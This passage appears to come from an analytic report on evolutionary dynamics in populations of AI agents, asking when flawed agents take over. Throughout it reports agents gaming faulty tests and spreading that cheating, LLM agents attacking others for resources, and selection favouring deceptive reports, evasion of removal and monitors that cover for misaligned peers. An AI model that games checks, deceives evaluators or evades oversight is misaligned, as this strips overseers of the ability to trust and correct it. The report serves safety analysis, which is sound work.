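| Game | Share of group-minded assistants, in groups of 4 | In groups of 64 | Welfare, in groups of 4 | In groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
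| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

No type reached fixation. The shares settled around a typical mix and kept fluctuating, because random changes reintroduce lost types faster than any type can take over. In each generation, each user's model has a 0.25 percent chance of changing, and so does their attitude. Among 512 users, that makes two or three changes per generation, so even a uniform population would rarely stay uniform for long.

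Selfish assistants still came to make up 81 to 91 percent of the population when groups were large. That meets a looser standard for takeover, but not the strict one. The looser standard may be more useful for real agents, since people keep editing prompts and new flaws keep appearing.

Small groups protected cooperation for the same reason as in the bacteria. If half of all assistants are group-minded, one in sixteen groups of four has only group-minded members, and such groups earn far more than mixed ones. A group of 64 almost never has only group-minded members. In the public goods game, a player also loses more by contributing in a large group. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64.

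These results show that strategies written by language models can produce payoffs that depend heavily on who else is in the group. When all assistants used the same model, welfare (the group's total payoff) with Claude or GPT strategies in the public goods game dropped sharply once the group-minded share fell to around 40 percent. Welfare doesn't show which type earns more, so this figure is not a tipping share.

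The simulation also copies less faithfully than the coding company's scheduler. A user who switches adopts another user's model and attitude but then draws a new strategy of that kind at random, because users usually can't see each other's exact strategies. Willis and colleagues intend their results as a guide to which mixes selection favors, not as a forecast of how fast real users would reach them.

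### Growth without inherited differences

Neither population could grow. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language model agents on a grid where they gathered energy, died when they ran out of it and could use 150 units of it to produce an offspring. The prompt described the surroundings and the possible actions but set no goal. Where energy was plentiful, the agents reproduced anyway, and their number grew exponentially over 200 steps with very few deaths. This experiment used only GPT-4o-mini because running a growing population was expensive.

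The result shows that language model agents can sustain exponential growth by their own choices, at least when reproduction is one of their options. But every agent had the same model and starting prompt, so the set-up gave no lineage an inherited advantage. Most agents reproduced as soon as they had enough energy to, while others saved up more first. Selection could act on such differences in behavior only if offspring tended to behave like their parents.

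In other runs, Masumori and Ikegami capped the population at 60 and let the agents share energy or kill each other for it. Once the population reached the cap, an agent could reproduce only after another had died, so replacement took over from growth. Agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash sometimes attacked others and so created the openings themselves. In the coding company, by contrast, agents lose their slots through crashes, and their behavior affects only who gets the slot afterwards.

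In a separate test, two agents stood next to each other with little energy and no supply. Agents running on GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, but in only 17 percent when a small change in the prompt's wording presented the situation as a game. These percentages could come from as few as six trials per prompt, so the true rates could differ considerably. A copy inherits this kind of variation, because the wording is part of its prompt. An experiment that gave different prompts to different founders on this grid would combine growth, replacement, heredity and interaction in one population.

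### Domesticated or feral

Pilgrim and Willis and their colleagues deliberately built selection into their populations. Researchers disagree about whether selection will also shape AI systems in the outside world, and with what result. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions and that competition will favor selfish ones. Müller and colleagues also expect AI systems to become capable of evolving soon. According to a summary of their work by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this evolution could be fast because AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful random mutations. The notes that small models left for their successors are a modest example of this kind of inheritance.

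The main objection is that people decide which AI systems get copied. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) compares AI development to domestication. Competition for survival made many wild animals aggressive and self-interested, while dogs evolved under breeders who did not let aggressive animals reproduce. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry concludes that AI systems are unlikely to become selfish or power-hungry, even in a fiercely competitive industry, because people will select for helpfulness.

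Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates domestication with what Müller and colleagues call a breeder scenario, and going feral with their ecosystem scenario. He counts today's methods as domestication because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. The two sides still disagree about whether selection by people produces agents that serve people, and about how securely people control the copying.

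The results of Pilgrim and colleagues support both sides of the first question. The experimenters fully controlled reproduction, so every market was a case of domestication. They got accurate agents when they charged for mistakes, as Boudry would expect, but agents that were wrong nine times out of ten when they charged for tokens. People who control copying get the traits they select for, along with any traits linked to them. Similarly, breeders who selected bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Human Progress makes a related point about breeds selected for aggression, which show that domestication depends on what the breeder wants.

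A defender of the domestication argument could fairly object that customers who check the work won't keep paying for wrong sums. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that poor performers are less likely to succeed with such customers, but point out that in some fields people can't check the results or don't bother to. At the coding company, for example, nobody checks whether the bugs are gone.

The simulation by Willis and colleagues exposes a different weakness in the comparison with domestication. A breeder whose dogs bite is likely to be among the first people bitten, but a user whose assistant takes more than its share of a common resource gets all of the benefit and bears only a small part of the damage. Humans controlled reproduction throughout the simulation, because every user chose freely which assistant to run. No single user controlled the outcome, though, and in large groups their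 choices produced a population of assistants that served nearly all of them badly. The comparison works best where one owner bears the consequences of the selection, as a company does with its own fleet.

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that AI is further from escaping human control over its copying than Müller and colleagues suggest. The most direct evidence comes from tests of self-copying, in which a freely available model has now copied itself across a simulated network. This undermines the idea that such an escape is technically out of reach. But in these tests people gave the instructions and removed the obstacles, and a population reproducing beyond anyone's control would have to manage without that help.

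Müller and colleagues think that partial control may not be enough, and recommend that human control over AI reproduction be absolute. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they compare the problem to antibiotic resistance, because any imperfect attempt at control selects for agents that can escape it. For example, suppose 10,000 unwanted copies are running on devices around the world, and ten have an inherited trait that helps them avoid removal. A clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, which leaves about 105 copies and raises the evasive share from 0.1 to almost 5 percent. If the survivors multiply at equal rates and a second clean-up removes the same proportions, about 71 percent of the remaining copies are evasive.

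This selection pressure exists only if some copies can already evade removal and their copies inherit that ability. A company that owns the machines can delete an agent whether or not it has the ability. The argument is therefore strongest for small models that can run on other people's devices, and weakest for large models in a data center. An agent in a data center has to keep people from noticing its misbehavior instead. If the coding company removes the agents it catches faking tests, the remaining fakers are those whose fakes are hardest to notice.

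## Which assumptions fail for AI agents, and which way does each failure push the result?

The formulas assume one flawed agent among honest ones. It passes its flaw only to its copies, and its line takes over or dies out before the next flaw appears. Each of these assumptions can fail in a real fleet of AI agents. Some failures make takeover far easier than the formulas predict, and a few make it harder.

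### A flaw that starts in many agents at once

Copies of one agent share a model, a prompt and tools, so a faulty update can reach thousands of them overnight. The flaw then has selection on its side from the start if the batch is above the tipping share x*. Under extremely strong selection, according to *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, such a batch is certain to take over. Under weaker selection, the chance rises gradually with the size of the batch. For a coding company of 10,000 agents with β = 0.1, the constant-size formula gives these chances of takeover:

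| Share of agents that the update makes flawed | Without spot checks (x* = 0.25) | With spot checks (x* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 76% | 8% |
| 40% | 98% | 50% |
| 50% | more than 99.9% | 92% |

A lone flawed agent in the same company has a chance of about one in a million at best.

A company can keep the batch small by releasing an update to a few percent of its agents first, but this protects it only if somebody inspects those agents before the next stage, because selection removes flawed agents too slowly. With spot checks and 5 percent of agents flawed, the flawed share shrinks by about 0.3 percent of its value per day, so halving it takes about 200 days. If the company extended a bad update to another 5 percent of agents every week, the flawed share would pass 40 percent in the ninth week, and selection would by then have removed only about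 one percentage point.

A change in the wording of the instructions can be enough to create a batch. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that returns the answer the faulty test expects. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents that worked in teams, were not told this and had no teammates' work to look at, 4 cheated. Selection could not undo such a change, because all agents in the fleet would have the same instructions and a cheater's copies would be no more likely to cheat than an honest agent's.

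### A flaw that keeps coming back

The standard calculation also assumes that flaws are so rare that each variant dies out or takes over before the next one arises. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) shows that this requires a mutation rate far below 1/N². In a company of 10,000 agents with 5,000 replacements a day, a rate of 1/N² would mean one flaw every 55 years, and flaws would have to be much rarer than that. Agents that run the same model on similar tasks probably make the same mistake far more often.

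The following calculation, which does not come from a published source, shows what happens when they do. Suppose each honest agent turns flawed at rate u per day. Selection changes the flawed share x at a rate of s·x(1 − x)(x − x*), where s combines the strength of selection with the speed of replacement. In the coding company at β = 0.1, s is 0.01 per day. If the population is so large that drift hardly matters, the share changes at a rate of

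dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)(x − x*) + u(1 − x) = s(1 − x)[x² − x*x + u/s]

The share rises whenever the bracket is positive. The bracket is smallest at x = x*/2, where it equals u/s − x*²/4. If it is positive there, it is positive everywhere, and the flaw takes over without any luck. The condition is therefore

u > s·x*²/4

With spot checks, x* is 0.4 and the limit is 4 percent of s, or 0.0004 per day. At that rate, an honest agent turns flawed about once in seven years, so a company of 10,000 agents gets four newly flawed ones a day. Without spot checks, the limit is 1.6 percent of s, or between one and two newly flawed agents a day.

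If errors produce eight flawed agents a day, twice the limit with spot checks, the company would wait about five million years for one of them to take over by luck alone. But together they raise the flawed share of the population to 40 percent in less than three years and to 90 percent in less than five. Once the share passes 40 percent, stopping the errors no longer helps, because selection then favors the flaw.

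When the error rate is below the limit, the flawed share settles at a low level where selection removes flawed agents as fast as errors create them. At half the limit, that level is about 6 percent, and the tipping share falls from 40 to 34 percent. Both are 20 percent when the error rate reaches the limit. A population can therefore be close to a takeover even if its flawed share has been stable for years. If that share is stable at 15 percent, a 7 percent increase in the error rate is enough to start a takeover.

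*Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* finds a similar jump in a coordination game where each type turns into the other at the same rate. Above a critical rate, about 0.11 in its example, only one of the two stable mixes remains. The type that does better among its own kind wins in that case, whereas the flawed type always wins if errors only turn honest agents into flawed ones.

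Repair has the opposite effect. If people restore each flawed agent at rate v and no new flaws arise, the same algebra shows that the flaw disappears from any starting share when v is above s(1 − x*)²/4. With spot checks, this threshold is 9 percent of s, so restoring each flawed agent once every three years on average would be enough. Such slow repair works because selection in this company is so weak, but it requires somebody to be able to tell which agents are flawed.

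New flaws can also differ from one another, which breaks the assumption of two types. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* analyzes a coordination game among three types in which each type's fitness rises with its own share. In the simple case where each type's payoff equals its share, a type's tipping share is one half against a single opponent and one third against two equally common opponents, because each opponent has fewer allies. A flaw therefore benefits if the honest agents come in two versions that reject each other's patches. The honest agents benefit if the flawed agents are split between two flaws that don't cover for each other.

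### Behavior that spreads without copying

In the models, a flaw spreads only when a flawed agent's copy takes a slot. But agents that work together also read each other's output, and an honest agent can start to cheat without being replaced. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the shared record contained only honest work, 4 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent when it contained a teammate's cheat that had passed the tests and was labeled "accepted". A single accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent, so the behavior doesn't have to be common before other agents pick it up.

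Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the record marked its code as accepted. On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

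Even slow contagion of this kind would change the tipping share. Suppose that an honest agent among flawed ones turns flawed at rate k per day, after subtracting any influence in the other direction, and that the rate is proportional to the flawed share. This adds k·x(1 − x) to the effect of selection, and the total is

s·x(1 − x)[x − (x* − k/s)]

Contagion therefore lowers the tipping share by k/s. In the company with spot checks, a contagion rate of 0.001 per day, or about one conversion every three years, lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3, which is below one third. At 0.004 per day, the tipping share disappears and the flaw has an advantage even when it is rare. The agents in Vaid's experiments changed their behavior within a single task.

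However, that behavior mostly did not last beyond the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation in 70 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Contagion can therefore spread a flaw through a team quickly. That flaw may disappear when the agents restart with a clean record, whereas a flaw in their instructions would remain.

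Catching cheats gives only partial protection if other agents can still see them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mostly before a cheat was accepted. With one cheater in an unlabeled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

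### Agents that design their successors

Standard models assume that mutations occur at random, regardless of whether they will be beneficial. An AI system that writes the next version's code or prompt can change many things at once and choose the changes for their effects. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as an endless tree of programs. Each program designs its successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that people give them.

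A program's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*, the factor by which its descendants multiply per generation, averaged geometrically over all future generations. Harris's takeover criterion divides all programs into two groups. If one group's long-run growth factor stays above the other's, its share approaches 100 percent.

Suppose flawed agents grow by 20 percent per generation for ten generations and then stop growing because their successors are hard to maintain, while honest agents grow by 5 percent throughout. The ratio of flawed to honest agents rises 3.8-fold in the first ten generations. It returns to its starting value about 27 generations after that and then falls towards zero. Someone who measured relative fitness only in the first ten generations would wrongly predict that the flawed agents take over.

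Evolution in this model can lower fitness forever, as happens when every program designs exactly one successor and each successor is slightly worse. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and at least a fixed fraction η of each program's offspring are locked copies, which are as fit as their parent and only ever reproduce themselves. Harris calls the second condition η-locking. A company roughly meets it by always keeping some agents on each old version. The weaker condition that a fraction η of offspring are at least as fit as their parent guarantees only a minimum for long-run growth, and average fitness can keep oscillating.

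The model has no drift, so shares follow the average growth rates exactly and a lone program with a lasting 20 percent advantage is certain to take over. In a large Moran population, the same program dies out five times in six. Programs in the model also don't interact, so there is no tipping share. The takeover criterion therefore shows the direction of selection once a lineage is established, but not how likely a single agent's lineage is to become established.

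*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies how fast directed variation works. Under natural selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behavior is rare at first. Learning removes this delay if agents pass on what they have learned, and agents that also generate and compare several variants of themselves adapt faster still. But if the evaluation has the wrong target, more search moves them towards the wrong behavior sooner. For the coding company, this suggests the error rate u would be highest for flaws that raise an agent's measured score, since the agents would be searching for them.

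### People who decide what counts as fitness

Humans can set fitness directly, but they have to judge agents by what they can see. Harris analyzes a case in which fitness is the sum of a part for real capability and a part for deceiving the evaluators. If programs inherit the two traits independently and both conditions above hold, evolution maximizes both, because fitness must approach its highest possible total, which requires each part to be at its maximum.

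For example, suppose one agent gets ten units of computing power for its repairs, and another that repairs equally well gets two more for misleading reports. The deceptive type then grows 1.2 times as fast and goes from 1 to 99 percent of the population in about 50 generations. It is harder to notice because it can do its job just as well. The result may not hold if deception takes effort away from repairs, because an agent could then no longer maximize both at once.

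Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective automated criteria, which would remove the reward for deceiving people but not the reward for exploiting the tests. The coding company already uses an automated criterion, the number of closed reports, and its flawed agents exploit it.

Punishing agents that look misaligned has a similar weakness. In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, people cut the reproduction of any agent they judge to be self-directed, and they are wrong in 10 percent of cases. Being helpful reduces an agent's growth by 10 percent, merely appearing helpful by 15 percent, and escaping human control by 20 percent. Selection then favors real helpfulness only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A smaller penalty favors agents that ignore people. A larger one favors agents that merely appear helpful, because people sometimes misjudge and penalize really helpful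 agents but never those that specialize in appearances.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a simple condition for a misaligned variant to spread. Aligned agents leave a share of their resources to humans, and misaligned ones keep everything. The variant spreads if the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fraction of resources lost, is smaller than that share. If aligned agents give up 20 percent and detected variants lose half of their resources, monitors must catch more than 40 percent of variants to prevent the spread.

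Monitoring can itself create a tipping share if the monitors come from the same population, since misaligned monitors report nothing. In this example, the tipping share is one half if honest monitors catch 80 percent of variants, and one fifth if they catch only 50 percent. Monitors from outside the population would keep the variant at a disadvantage at any share. Mohseni expects detection to get harder as AI systems become more capable, but that is an assumption, not a result of the model.

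### Copies that fail together

Agents in the Moran process disappear one at a time. Real copies of an AI agent share model weights, software and data centers, so one failure can stop all of them. The makeup of the population then depends on which agents people restart.

According to Lo and Zhao, shared failures can favor alignment even when helping humans slows an agent's growth. In a normal generation (one cycle of training and deployment), helping humans reduces an agent's growth by a fraction c. With probability p, a generation instead brings a shared failure, after which people try to restart the helpful agents. Each lineage passes on a fixed share of helpful behavior, and lineages with different shares compete.

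Because growth multiplies across generations, a single near-total loss can outweigh many good generations. Helpful agents therefore protect their lineage against such losses. Suppose failures occur in a fraction p of generations and helpfulness lowers an agent's fitness by a fraction c. If people always choose correctly, give no other rewards and are the only ones who can restart agents, the most successful lineage has a helpful share of p/c, capped at one. With p at 5 percent and c at 10 percent, that share is one half. It falls to 45 percent if people choose correctly only 95 percent of the time, and to 24 percent if lineages can also restart themselves with a fifth of the capacity that people have.

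Growth weakens this protection when humans can restart only a limited number of agents. Suppose people choose perfectly and the AI population's own capacity to restart is at first a tenth of what humans offer each agent. The favored helpful share is then about 40 percent. If the population doubles, each agent gets half as much human help and the share falls to 31 percent. It falls to 12 percent at four times the original size and to zero above 5.3 times. This effect doesn't depend on drift, and it disappears if AI systems can't restart themselves.

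The insurance also requires the copies in a lineage to act independently. If they all do the same thing in each generation, selection favors either complete helpfulness or none. With the same failure rate and cost, and humans who choose perfectly, helpfulness then survives only if the lineage's own capacity is below about 16 percent of the human capacity, compared with 53 percent for independent copies. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 parameter combinations from ranges they call illustrative, and selection favored some helpfulness in only 7.9 percent of them, even though no lineage could restart itself.

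In the coding company, an outage could reverse a nearly complete takeover. If 80 percent of agents are flawed and people are nine times as likely to restart an honest agent as a flawed one, the flawed share drops to 31 percent. That is below the tipping share only if the company uses spot checks. If people instead restart the agents that closed the most reports, the outage raises the flawed share.

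### Direction of each failure

In the table, a direction is "derived" if it follows from a mathematical model, "measured" if it was observed in an experiment, and "conjectured" if it is plausible but untested.

| Assumption | How it fails for AI agents | Effect on the variant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variant starts alone | An update changes many copies at once | Helps, decisively above x* | Derived |
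| Flaws arise one at a time | The same flaw recurs | Helps, and makes luck unnecessary above s·x*²/4 | Derived |
| Nobody repairs variants | People restore flawed agents | Hinders, if people can identify them | Derived |
| There are only two types | Honest agents or flaws come in several kinds | Helps if honest agents are divided, hinders if flaws are | Derived |
| Only copying spreads the flaw | Agents imitate each other | Helps, but a restart may undo it | Spread of cheating measured by Vaid, effect on takeover derived |
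| Variation is blind | Agents design their successors | Helps if the flaw raises measured scores | Faster adaptation derived, higher error rate conjectured |
| Payoffs reflect real merit | People reward what looks good | Helps if the flaw looks good | Derived by Harris; Pilgrim and colleagues measured a related effect when they charged for tokens |
| Detection stays equally good | More capable agents hide flaws better | Helps | Conjectured |
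| Agents fail independently | Copies fail together and people choose which to restart | Hinders if people choose well, but less as the AI population grows | Derived by Lo and Zhao |
| Agents are copied one at a time | One agent fills many slots | Lowers the one-third threshold, but can raise the chance of takeover in large populations | Derived |
| Population size is constant | The fleet grows | Slow growth helps under very weak selection, fast growth prevents fixation | Derived, with partial support from the simulations of Ashcroft and colleagues |
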